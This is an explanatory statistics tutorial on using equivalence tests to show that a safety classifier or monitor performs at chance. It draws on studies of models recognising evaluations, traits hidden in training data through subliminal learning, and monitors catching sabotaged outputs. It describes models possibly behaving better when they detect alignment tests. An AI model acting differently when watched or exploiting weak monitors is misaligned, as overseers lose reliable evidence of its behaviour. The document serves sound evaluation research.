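# Equivalence testing for showing that a safety classifier performs at chance

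## What it means for a safety classifier to perform at chance

A safety classifier scores how likely an AI system's output is to be bad, for example deceptive, sabotaged, or written under a hidden instruction. The classifier can be a probe (a small statistical model that reads the AI system's internal activity), a language model prompted for a verdict, a reward model (which predicts how highly people would rate an answer), or a person with a rating form. It performs at chance when it ranks a bad output above an acceptable one only half the time.

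Most research on safety classifiers aims to show that they beat chance, and ordinary significance tests suit that purpose. Sometimes, though, researchers need to show that a classifier does not beat chance. An ordinary test cannot show this, because a result of "not significantly better than chance" is usual when the classifier is worthless but also common when the sample is too small to tell. Equivalence testing, which developed in clinical trials, addresses this problem.

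### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well language models can tell a test from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of AI models under evaluation and 333 from deployment, meaning ordinary use outside any test. A language model acting as judge reads a transcript and answers up to five closed questions about it, for example whether the output is going to a user or to someone who will grade it. The transcript's score is the share of answers that come out as "evaluation":

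score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

Here K is the number of questions, and each v is 1 for "evaluation" and 0 for "deployment". Five questions give six possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

Positives are outputs that have the behaviour of interest (here, the test transcripts), and negatives are outputs that do not. The same terms apply to sabotage or deception, although a test transcript is not bad in itself.

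A classifier turns a score into a decision by flagging everything at or above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of positives it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives it flags. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real traffic. It flagged as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test, and 5.38% of real conversations. A detector that flagged 99% of everything would have a similar true-positive rate but couldn't tell tests from real traffic. At any one threshold, a classifier performs at chance when the two rates are equal.

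### The ROC curve and the area under it

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. Doctors use the same curve for diagnostic tests, and *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a review for radiologists, defines it as sensitivity against one minus specificity. If a classifier scores at random, its curve follows the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. A perfect classifier's curve goes straight up the left side and then across the top.

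The AUROC is the area under this curve. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) showed, for medical ratings, that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance.

Six outputs are enough to compute one by hand. Suppose three positives score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and three negatives score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.0. That makes nine pairs. Each pair earns 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise:

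| | Negative at 0.6 | Negative at 0.4 | Negative at 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive at 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive at 0.6 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Positive at 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entries add up to 6.5, so the AUROC is 6.5/9, or about 0.72. The curve gives the same answer:

| Flag scores of at least | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
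| 0.2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.0 | 1 | 1 |

Starting from the bottom left corner and joining these points with straight lines encloses an area of 13/18, which is again 0.72.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Li and colleagues chose it partly for this reason. A question that mentions evaluation may make a judge more inclined to answer "evaluation" about everything, but a uniform shift in the scores doesn't change their order. Across twelve judges, they found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance.

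An AUROC below 0.5 is also a departure from chance. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.3 ranks the classes in the wrong order more often than not, and reversing its scores gives an AUROC of 0.7. So showing that a classifier performs at chance requires ruling out values well below 0.5 as well as well above it.

### Who needs to show chance performance

Developers test models before release, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The resulting error can go in either direction, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) explains. Models may act worse than they would in real use if they think they are in a simulation, and better if they recognise an alignment test. A developer would therefore like to say that its test transcripts look just like those from deployment.

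Williams and colleagues took real coding sessions by OpenAI staff, had a newer model regenerate the last turn, and used another model to simulate the results of its tool calls. A discriminator then saw the real and simulated endings in random order and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Once the simulator had access to the original session, the code and a database of past tool results, that figure rose to 49.5%, which the paper describes as close to parity. Like the AUROC, the discriminator's accuracy is a rate of correct ranking, but it is computed over matched pairs instead of all pairs.

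The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar claim about its own test environment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) showed models one transcript of institute staff using the coding assistant Claude Code and one that their simulator had produced from the same kinds of task. Most models identified the simulated transcript less than 50% of the time, and the best did so 62% of the time. The summary describes these results as "near-chance accuracy". Whether 62% is near enough to chance depends on how much a 12-point advantage would distort the evaluation, and Souly and colleagues set no margin for deciding this.

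The same problem arises in research on training data. In *subliminal learning*, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In the main experiments of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a "teacher" model that favours owls, for instance, writes only sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to share the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) calls the patterns in such data "invisible to human inspection". In testable terms, a human rater who tried to sort the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones would get an AUROC of about 0.5.

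An evaluator may also report that a monitor fails because it performs at chance. A monitor is a safety classifier that watches an AI system at work, and a developer may cite it as a reason to think the system is safe. A finding that the monitor performs at chance removes that reason. If the finding is mistaken, the evaluator rejects a monitor that was weak but useful, whereas a developer or researcher who makes the same mistake overlooks a real signal.

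### Why an interval that contains 0.5 is not enough

An AUROC from a finite sample is an estimate, and with few outputs it varies a lot from sample to sample. In the example with six outputs, the AUROC would have dropped from 0.72 to 0.44 if the positive at 0.8 had scored 0.0. The standard error measures the typical size of this sampling noise as the standard deviation of the estimate over many repetitions of the same study. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that, over many repetitions, gives ranges containing the true value 95% of the time.

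Finding 0.5 inside such an interval does not show that the classifier is at chance. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) provides an example, using simulated tasks in which language models control two robots. Some episodes were clean, and others carried a sham intervention, a harmless note with the same tag and length as the one an attacker would plant. Singh tested whether a classifier could tell sham episodes from clean ones using only the records of how each had run.

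In a first campaign of 160 episodes, a logistic regression distinguished sham episodes from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.631 (interval 0.526 to 0.736). The different kinds of episode had launched in a fixed order, so their start times helped identify them. Singh then ran a new campaign with a random launch order. A service failure destroyed 24 of the planned episodes, leaving 23 sham and 25 clean ones for the comparison. The logistic regression now scored 0.463 (interval 0.293 to 0.633), and a second classifier built from decision trees scored 0.470 (interval 0.315 to 0.636). Both intervals contain 0.5, which was the criterion Singh had registered in advance, so the prediction counted as correct.

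The problem is that the intervals also contain values other than chance. The logistic regression's interval extends up to 0.633, so it includes 0.631, the value from the campaign where the separation was real. Random launch order may well have removed the clue, and there is good reason to expect that it would, but these 48 episodes cannot rule out a remaining separation of the same size. At the other end, reversing the scores turns 0.293 into 0.707.

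Singh warns that intervals containing chance "do not establish conditional privacy", the requirement that an attacker cannot tell which kind of episode it is in from what it sees before acting. Singh gives the same warning about how often robots came too close to each other, which happened in 2 of the 23 sham episodes and 1 of the 25 clean ones. The intervals for those two rates overlap, but the overlap does "not establish equivalence". Singh also writes of an earlier set of non-significant tests that "Nonrejection does not establish equivalence."

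A classifier that performs better than chance can easily meet this criterion when the sample is small. An interval 0.34 wide implies a standard error of about 0.087. If the classifier's true AUROC were 0.60, a modest but real ability to separate the classes, the interval would still contain 0.5 in roughly four studies out of five, assuming normally distributed error. With ten times as many episodes, the same classifier's interval would contain 0.5 in about one study out of twenty.

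To show that a classifier performs at chance, a study needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude every AUROC that would matter. A wide interval around 0.5 shows only that the study did not detect a separation, and it might well have missed one. The narrow interval need not contain 0.5. For example, an interval from 0.502 to 0.518 shows a real departure from chance, but a tiny one. In an equivalence test, researchers decide beforehand how large a departure still counts as chance, and the data must then rule out anything larger.

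### Three claims of rising strength

People use "at chance" for claims that differ a good deal in strength:

1. This classifier ranks the two classes at chance on average. Its AUROC is 0.5, or close enough.
2. This classifier is useless at every threshold. Wherever the threshold sits, it flags the same share of positives as of negatives.
3. No classifier can separate the two classes.

Each claim implies the ones above it but none of the ones below. For example, if two positives score 1.0 and 0.2 and two negatives both score 0.6, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, because one positive scores above both negatives and the other scores below both. Yet a threshold of 0.8 catches half of the positives with no false alarms, so the classifier is still useful.

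Concluding that no classifier can beat chance is a larger step. In Singh's first campaign, logistic regression scored 0.631 and decision trees scored 0.449 on the same records, and the interval for the trees contained 0.5. Anyone who had run only the trees might have reported that sham and clean episodes looked alike. Li and colleagues found something similar when one of their questions for judges was useful for five of six models but performed at chance for the sixth, GPT-5.4.

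An AUROC near 0.5, even with a narrow interval, supports only a claim about average ranking, but published descriptions often go further. "Invisible to human inspection" may be true of human readers, but it doesn't imply that number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for owls are inseparable from ordinary ones. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites work that identifies the subliminal portion of an otherwise benign dataset. Souly and colleagues describe their simulated coding sessions as "nearly indistinguishable from deployment data", but they measured only how a few models performed with a particular set of prompts.

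## Testing whether the AUROC is close enough to 0.5

An equivalence test can support the claim that a classifier's average ranking is close to chance. An ordinary significance test assumes that the AUROC is exactly 0.5, whereas an equivalence test assumes that it differs from 0.5 by at least a set amount. Researchers may reject that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it, so a study that is too small tends to fail to show that the classifier is at chance.

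The set amount is called the equivalence margin and is written as ±δ (delta). The next section covers how to choose it. The examples here use a δ of 0.05, so any AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 counts as chance.

### Two one-sided tests

The usual procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". It splits the starting assumption into two null hypotheses, the statements that the data may or may not reject:

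- Lower null: the true AUROC is 0.5 − δ or less.
- Upper null: the true AUROC is 0.5 + δ or more.

Each null has its own statistic, which measures how far inside the margin the estimated AUROC lies, in standard errors. Writing A for the estimate and SE for its standard error:

z_lower = (A − (0.5 − δ)) / SE

z_upper = ((0.5 + δ) − A) / SE

Suppose a probe has an estimated AUROC of 0.52 with a standard error of 0.015. Then z_lower is 0.07/0.015, or 4.67, and z_upper is 0.03/0.015, or 2.00. Each statistic gives a p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the true AUROC lay exactly on that edge of the margin. The p-values are about 0.000002 for the lower edge and 0.023 for the upper. Researchers declare equivalence only if both are below 0.05, which requires both statistics to exceed 1.645. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*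 explains that it is common to report only the larger p-value, since it determines the result. This probe therefore passes with p = 0.023.

When a paper mentions an equivalence test, it helps to check which hypothesis is the null. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which studies the small parts of a language model thought to carry out particular tasks, uses the term for a test whose null hypothesis is that a probability lies within a tolerance of ½. Rejecting this null shows that the probability differs from ½ by more than the tolerance, but failing to reject it doesn't show that the probability is close to ½.

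### Why the interval is 90% and not 95%

TOST can also be done with a confidence interval, which is easier to apply to a published result. The upper test passes when A + 1.645 × SE is below 0.5 + δ, and the lower test passes when A − 1.645 × SE is above 0.5 − δ. A − 1.645 × SE and A + 1.645 × SE are the ends of the 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% on each side. So a classifier passes TOST at the 5% level exactly when its 90% interval lies between 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ. For the probe, the interval runs from 0.495 to 0.545.

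A 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so requiring it to fit inside the margin means running each test at the 2.5% level, which is legitimate but stricter. With the same standard error, an estimate of 0.525 has a 90% interval that ends just below 0.55 and a 95% interval that ends at 0.554, so it would pass with the 90% interval but fail with the 95% interval.

TOST needs no correction for running two tests, because researchers can declare equivalence only if they reject both nulls. A correction is necessary when any one of several rejections would be enough to make the claim, since each extra test then adds another chance of a false positive. *Testing for equivalence* (2018) notes that at most one of the two nulls in an equivalence test can be true. Here, the true AUROC cannot be both below 0.45 and above 0.55. If it is 0.56, researchers would have to reject the upper null to declare equivalence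 wrongly, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to reject the lower null as well cannot make this error more likely.

### Four possible outcomes

An equivalence test and an ordinary test of "AUROC = 0.5" test different hypotheses, so a study can pass either, both or neither. The table shows four imaginary studies of a probe, three with the same estimated AUROC. The ordinary test uses the 95% interval, and the equivalence test (TOST) uses the 90% interval.

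| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | p, ordinary test | 90% interval | Larger p, TOST | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.030 | 0.461 to 0.579 | 0.50 | 0.471 to 0.569 | 0.16 | Inconclusive |
| 0.52 | 0.015 | 0.491 to 0.549 | 0.18 | 0.495 to 0.545 | 0.023 | Equivalent only |
| 0.52 | 0.008 | 0.504 to 0.536 | 0.012 | 0.507 to 0.533 | 0.0001 | Different and equivalent |
| 0.54 | 0.015 | 0.511 to 0.569 | 0.008 | 0.515 to 0.565 | 0.25 | Different, not equivalent |

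The inconclusive study is the easiest to misreport. Its estimate lies well inside the margin and its ordinary test is far from significant, but the data are compatible with an AUROC of 0.56. Singh's campaign of 48 robot episodes was also inconclusive. Its standard error was about 0.087, and with a margin of 0.05, the 90% interval can fit inside the margin only if the standard error is below about 0.030, so no result from a study that size could have passed the equivalence test.

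A probe that is "different and equivalent" has some ability to rank the classes, but too little to matter if the margin was well chosen. In a psychology example from Lakens, a difference in mood between two groups was inconclusive with 15 people per group. With 200 per group, the same difference was both significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than the half-point margin. Lakens therefore advises against summarizing a passed equivalence test as "no effect" and recommends stating the margin wherever the result appears, including in the abstract.

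In the last row, the AUROC's departure from 0.5 may still be smaller than the margin, since the interval includes values such as 0.52. To claim that the probe is better than chance by an amount that matters, researchers would need the whole interval to be above 0.55. Lakens calls this a minimum-effect test.

### When the lower edge matters

TOST includes the lower null because a classifier with an AUROC well below 0.5 becomes useful once someone reverses its scores, and a few labelled examples are enough to discover this. The lower null also matters for a claim that a model cannot distinguish a test from deployment, because a model that consistently picks the wrong transcript as real can distinguish the two, even if it labels them the wrong way round.

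An upper bound is enough when nobody will reverse the scores. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a monitor, used as its developer uses it, does not meaningfully help rank sabotaged outputs above honest ones. An AUROC of 0.40 supports that conclusion at least as well as 0.50 does. The evaluator can drop the lower null and run only the upper test, which passes when the top of the 90% interval is below 0.5 + δ. The one-sided test needs less data. In Lakens's example, which compares the means of two groups with a margin of half a standard deviation, the two-sided test needs 88 people per group for a 90% chance of passing, and the one-sided test needs 70.

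The evaluator has to make this choice before seeing the results. Otherwise, they might call the lower edge irrelevant only after the interval has crossed it.

### From drug trials to the AUROC

TOST came into general use through the approval of generic drugs, where a manufacturer has to show that its version delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987), written at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared TOST with the method then in common use. Under that method, a company tested for any difference at the 5% level. If it found none, and estimated that the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin, it declared the drugs equivalent.

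Researchers still defend null results with this method, but Schuirmann showed that more precise data can stop it from finding equivalence. Suppose a small study has a margin of 20 units and observes a difference of 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is high enough, so the company declares equivalence. With a standard error of 2, the same difference is significant and the company can't declare equivalence, although a true difference of 20 is now far less plausible. TOST gives the opposite answer in both cases. The older method also has no fixed error rate. In one of Schuirmann's examples, the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence when the true difference was at the edge of the margin reached 9.6%, and it approaches 20% in large studies.

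Schuirmann's test compares two averages. *A New Approach to Equivalence Assessment in Standard Comparative Bioavailability Trials* (Wellek, 1996) introduces a test for the probability that a random value from one group exceeds a random value from the other. If the groups are the scores of positives and negatives, with no ties, this probability is the AUROC. The null hypothesis is that this probability is at most ½ − ε₁ or at least ½ + ε₂, so the margin can be wider on one side than the other. Wellek estimates the probability with the Mann-Whitney statistic, the same count of winning pairs that gave 6.5 out of 9 in the example with six outputs.

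The hypotheses match those of TOST, but the cutoff is different. Wellek's test passes when the estimate lies within c standard errors of the centre of the margin. For a symmetric margin, c solves

Φ(c − δ/SE) − Φ(−c − δ/SE) = 0.05

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The left side is the chance of passing when the true AUROC sits on the edge of the margin, and the equation sets that chance to exactly 5%. TOST uses c = δ/SE − 1.645, which makes the chance less than 5%. With a margin of 0.05, the chance is just under 5% at a standard error of 0.020 but only about 0.4% at 0.030. Romano (2005), in *Optimal testing of equivalence hypotheses*, proved that the solution to the equation is always larger than TOST's cutoff, and that for a normal estimate with a known standard error no other test at the same level has more power. Power here means the probability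 of declaring equivalence when the true AUROC is a stated value inside the margin.

How much this matters depends on the standard error. The table below gives both cutoffs for a margin of 0.05, treating the standard error as known.

| Standard error | TOST passes estimates within | Wellek's test passes estimates within | Power at a true AUROC of 0.5, TOST | Power at a true AUROC of 0.5, Wellek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
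| 0.020 | 0.0171 of 0.5 | 0.0172 of 0.5 | 61% | 61% |
| 0.030 | 0.0007 of 0.5 | 0.0074 of 0.5 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.035 | never passes | 0.0061 of 0.5 | 0% | 14% |

TOST and the most powerful test are interchangeable in a reasonably precise study. In *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, Campbell and Gustafson (2021) recommend the most powerful test when samples are very small. The choice decides the result in one example from their code for comparing two means, where simulated samples of 40 and 26 give p = 0.054 with TOST and p = 0.013 with the most powerful test.

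The extra power is less useful than it looks for a claim about a safety classifier. In the bottom row, an estimate of exactly 0.5 would pass Wellek's test even though its 90% interval, from 0.442 to 0.558, extends past both equivalence margins. The error rate is still 5%, but a classifier truly at chance passes only 14% of the time. That is less than three times as often as a classifier at the margin, so a pass from such an imprecise study is weak evidence. The test also assumes that the standard error is known, which is an idealisation, and Romano notes that no uniformly most powerful test exists without that assumption. Wellek substitutes an estimate, and found in simulations that the error rate held up even with samples of 10.

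Wellek's original test assumes continuous scores, and its published code, *R/mawi.R*, counts a tied pair as zero instead of one half. Ties are frequent for judges like those of Li and colleagues, which give only six distinct scores. If 30% of pairs tied, the code would give a judge at chance 0.35 instead of 0.5. *A distribution-free two-sample equivalence test allowing for tied observations* (Wellek and Hampel, 1999) provides a version that drops the tied pairs and tests the probability that the positive example scores higher in the remaining pairs. To convert an AUROC margin to a margin for this probability, divide it by the share of untied pairs. With 30% ties, a margin of 0.05 becomes about 0.071.

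Software can also test the wrong quantity. *Robust TOST Procedures*, a guide to an R package on CRAN, lists a Wilcoxon version of TOST that tests how far one distribution has shifted relative to the other, in the units of the score. A reader could mistake it for a test of the AUROC because the Wilcoxon and Mann-Whitney tests are closely related. The Brunner-Munzel option is based on probabilities, as the AUROC is.

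### A recent test of coding judges

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WITNESSGYM*, applied TOST to a claim like those safety researchers make about realistic tests. They built a benchmark of 1,300 software bugs, which an AI coding agent inserted into real Java projects. Agents taking the benchmark have to write a test that exposes the bug. The inserted bugs would be poor stand-ins for real ones if they looked artificial, so Qi and colleagues checked whether language models could tell the two apart.

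They sampled 700 inserted bugs and matched each to a historical bug from the same project with an edit of similar size. Two judges, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw the code changes without labels showing which were inserted. Each judge rated every change on its own three times for how likely it was to be an inserted bug. Each judge also saw every matched pair twice, with left and right swapped, and picked the more realistic change. The primary measure was accuracy on the pairs.

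The margin was 0.45 to 0.55, and the whole 90% interval had to lie inside it. Qi and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling entire groups of related judgments, because three ratings of the same change are not independent.

| Measure | Judge | Estimate | 90% interval | Inside the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs (primary) | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.516 | 0.491 to 0.542 | Yes |
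| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.521 | 0.496 to 0.546 | Yes |
| Accuracy on single changes | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.517 | 0.501 to 0.534 | Yes |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.521 | 0.505 to 0.537 | Yes |
| AUROC on single changes | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.512 | 0.494 to 0.531 | Yes |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.513 | 0.494 to 0.531 | Yes |
| AUROC on pairs (supplementary) | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.517 | 0.487 to 0.546 | Yes |
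| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.524 | 0.495 to 0.553 | No |

The test in the last row failed narrowly. The interval reached 0.55252, and its width implies that the larger of the two p-values is about 0.07. Wellek's cutoff would have given the same result, since at this precision it is practically the same as TOST's. Qi and colleagues report that equivalence is "not established" for this measure, but they had named accuracy on pairs as the primary measure, so the main result stands. The AUROC is still the more detailed of the two measures on pairs, because it uses the judge's stated probabilities, while accuracy uses only its picks.

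Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on single changes is a real example of "different and equivalent". The published interval implies a standard error of just under 0.01, which puts the estimate a little more than two standard errors above 0.5. The judge can probably spot inserted bugs slightly better than chance, but by less than the equivalence margin.

A judge that had misunderstood the task would also score near 0.5. To guard against this, Qi and colleagues took 100 of the pairs and added obvious oddities to the inserted bug, such as needless helper functions and unnatural comments. They required each judge to reach 80% accuracy on these altered pairs, with a 95% interval entirely above 50%. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 92.0% (interval 87.0% to 96.0%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.5% (78.5% to 89.5%). Both judges could therefore recognise crude artificial edits, but the check does not show how subtle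 an edit they would have caught.

The individual judgments were unstable. When Qi and colleagues swapped left and right, GPT-5.6-Terra chose the same change in 68% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also chose the left-hand change 55% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders balances out this preference in the average, but the preference still adds noise to the judgments, and a more consistent judge might do better with the same material. Qi and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two judges under this protocol, and write that the results "do not establish equivalence between the broader distributions" of inserted and historical bugs.

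### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over the AUROC's possible values before the study, and update it with the data to get a posterior. In one approach, researchers call the margin a region of practical equivalence, or ROPE. They find the narrowest range that holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability and declare equivalence if it fits inside the ROPE. According to Lakens, this gives the same result as TOST when the prior is flat and the range is 90%. The usual 95% range makes the test stricter than TOST.

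The other approach, the interval Bayes factor, measures how much the data change the odds that the AUROC lies inside the region (FORRT, *Meaningful results for meaningful hypotheses*). Common thresholds for declaring equivalence are 3 and 10.

These methods can disagree sharply. The inconclusive study described earlier had an estimate of 0.52 and a standard error of 0.03. Under a prior that treats every AUROC from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability that the AUROC lies between 0.45 and 0.55 is 10% before the data (odds of 1 to 9) and about 83% after (odds of nearly 5 to 1), so the Bayes factor is about 44. That is far above either threshold, although a 17% probability remains that the AUROC lies outside the margin, and both TOST and the ROPE rule are inconclusive. The Bayes factor is so high largely because the prior gives most of its weight to AUROCs that few people would have expected.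 If the prior covers only 0.4 to 0.6, the same data give a Bayes factor of about 5.

Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues compared the three methods in *Decisions about equivalence* (2023) by simulating two groups of normally distributed values. They found that the interval Bayes factor had more power than the other two. TOST and the ROPE rule generally needed over 250 cases per group to be useful, even with margins of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, 0.2 standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.556, or 0.056 above chance, which is close to the margin of 0.05 used here. The researchers recommended the Bayes factor, especially for small samples, but acknowledge in *Preprint*, a synopsis on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, that it also declared equivalence wrongly more often.

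Campbell and Gustafson objected that this made the comparison unfair, since any test gains power if it is allowed more errors. They reran the simulations with every method adjusted to the same maximum error rate, and the Bayes factor, the ROPE rule and the most powerful frequentist test then had almost identical power. They also pointed out that the Bayes factor's rate of false equivalence in the original simulations had exceeded 60% for a margin of 0.1 standard deviations. Linde's group replied in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024) that adjusted versions have little bearing on practice because researchers use the customary thresholds, but researchers who use those thresholds also get the error rates that come with them.

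Göppert, Meyen and Franz raised a separate objection in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*. A Bayes factor can favour equivalence, favour a real difference, or be too close to 1 to decide, and the original comparison had merged the last two as "no evidence for equivalence". When they reran the simulations with the three outcomes separated, the Bayes factor was indecisive more often when a real difference existed than when the groups were equivalent. This biases the method towards declaring equivalence, and changing the thresholds symmetrically did not remove the bias. The group reported the same bias in *Comparing hypothesis tests using regions of support* (2024), but did not find it in rules that check whether an interval fits inside the equivalence region.

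A method that favours equivalence is a poor default for safety classifiers, because a false declaration of equivalence can hide a real signal. Someone who prefers Bayes factors can simulate classifiers on the edge of the margin and raise the threshold until no more than 5% of them are declared equivalent to chance. The usual thresholds of 3 or 10 may be far too low. In Campbell and Gustafson's simulations, the thresholds that achieved a 5% error rate ranged from 4 to 196, depending on the sample size, the margin and the prior.

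## Choosing the equivalence margin

The same data can pass or fail an equivalence test depending on the margin. The example probe, whose 90% interval ended at 0.545, passes with a margin of 0.05, but its result is inconclusive with a margin of 0.04. "At chance" means only that performance is within the margin of chance, so readers need to know the margin to understand the claim.

Papers often omit the equivalence margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited published claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original. None of the 16 eligible claims stated a numerical margin in advance.

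A stated margin can also be too wide. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran, which had to come within two percentage points of the standard drug's rate of strokes and embolisms. Ximelagatran met that margin, but an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration judged the margin too wide. The agency refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of possible liver damage.

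A defensible margin depends on how someone would use the classifier's scores and what consequences each AUROC would have for that use. Those consequences differ greatly between reading the highest-scoring outputs, pooling many outputs from one source, and repeatedly selecting outputs by score.

### Reading the highest-scoring outputs

Suppose a developer has people read every output that a monitor flags, and sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of acceptable outputs. What fraction of bad outputs would a monitor with an AUROC of 0.55 catch?

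The AUROC alone doesn't determine this, so the calculation needs a model of the scores. Assume that both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread. Measure scores in standard deviations, and let the negatives have a mean of 0 and the positives a mean of d. The difference between a random positive and a random negative is then normal with mean d and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2), or d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

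where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an AUROC of 0.55, Φ⁻¹ is 0.126 and d is 0.178. The threshold that flags 1% of negatives is 2.326, which is 2.149 standard deviations above the positives' mean. The share of positives above it is 1 − Φ(2.149), or about 1.6%.

Out of 1,000 sabotaged outputs, this monitor would catch about 16, while reading a random 1% of outputs would catch about 10. If the monitor is supposed to be the main safeguard, the extra six hardly matter, so a margin of 0.05 is strict enough.

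The developer can also start from the lowest catch rate that would be useful and work back to the margin. Suppose the monitor would be worth having only if it caught at least twice as many bad outputs as random reading, which means a catch rate of 2%. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.576, so the margin would be about 0.076.

A small gain matters more when catching one sabotaged output is enough to expose an AI system. If the system sabotages 100 outputs, random reading has a 63% chance of catching at least one. The monitor raises that to 80%, assuming it catches or misses each output independently.

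These results depend heavily on the assumption of equal spread. *Ready to ROC?* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken, 2025) points out that the ROC curve is symmetric when the two classes have equal variance and lopsided when they don't. If the positives' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as the negatives', a monitor with the same AUROC of 0.55 would catch about 8% of positives instead of 1.6%. Even when the AUROC is inside the margin, some positives can score above every negative, so a margin derived this way needs a separate check of the low-false-positive tail.

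### Pooling many outputs from one source

Often the aim is to classify a source rather than a single output. A monitor may score everything one AI agent writes in a week, or someone may want to know which of two models produced a dataset, as in research on subliminal learning. In these cases, weak evidence from each output accumulates.

Keep the same model of the scores, and suppose that someone adds up the scores of k outputs from one source. If the outputs are independent, the two sums have means of 0 and kd, and both have a standard deviation of √k. The gap between the means is therefore √k × d standard deviations, and

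pooled AUROC = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

A classifier with an AUROC of only 0.51 per output can separate the classes almost perfectly when its scores are pooled over enough outputs. Φ⁻¹(0.51) is 0.0251. Pooling 100 outputs multiplies this by 10, to 0.251, which gives a pooled AUROC of 0.60. Pooling 10,000 outputs multiplies it by 100, to 2.51, which gives a pooled AUROC of 0.99.

The margin per output depends on how well someone may be allowed to identify the source from k pooled outputs. It is roughly the highest acceptable pooled AUROC minus 0.5, divided by √k. To keep the pooled AUROC below 0.60, the margin has to be about 0.01 for 100 outputs and 0.001 for 10,000.

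This matters for the bug benchmark of Qi and colleagues, where GPT-5.6-Terra had an AUROC of 0.512 on single code changes, with an interval reaching 0.531. If a judge were told that 100 changes were either all inserted or all historical, it could pool its scores. By the formula, its pooled AUROC would be 0.62 if the true single-change AUROC were 0.512, and 0.78 if it were 0.531. The margin of 0.05 suits an agent that sees the bugs one at a time and keeps no memory between them, but it would be too wide for an agent that could compare them.

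The formula assumes that every output from a bad source carries the signal. If only a tenth do, the average shift is a tenth as large, and pooling 10,000 outputs at an AUROC of 0.51 gives a pooled AUROC of 0.60 instead of 0.99.

It also assumes that outputs are independent, which is often unrealistic because outputs from one source tend to share a style or topic. If the scores of outputs from the same source have a correlation of even 0.01, 10,000 outputs provide only about as much information as 99 independent ones, and the pooled AUROC again falls to 0.60. But someone who can correct for style and topic may remove much of that correlation, so a cautious researcher will assume independence when setting the margin.

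### Repeated selection

Developers also use classifiers to select outputs. A developer may generate two answers to each prompt, keep the one that a reward model scores higher, train on the kept answers and repeat. If the reward model slightly favours answers with some unwanted trait, the trait becomes more common with each round.

Let p be the share of outputs with the trait, and let A be the AUROC, with the outputs that have the trait as positives. Of the random pairs, a share p² have the trait in both outputs, and 2p(1 − p) have it in exactly one. The output with the trait wins a share A of those mixed pairs, so after one round

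new p = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

Dividing by the new share without the trait shows what happens to the odds, p/(1 − p). Selection multiplies them by

(1 + 2(A − ½)(1 − p)) / (1 − 2(A − ½)p)

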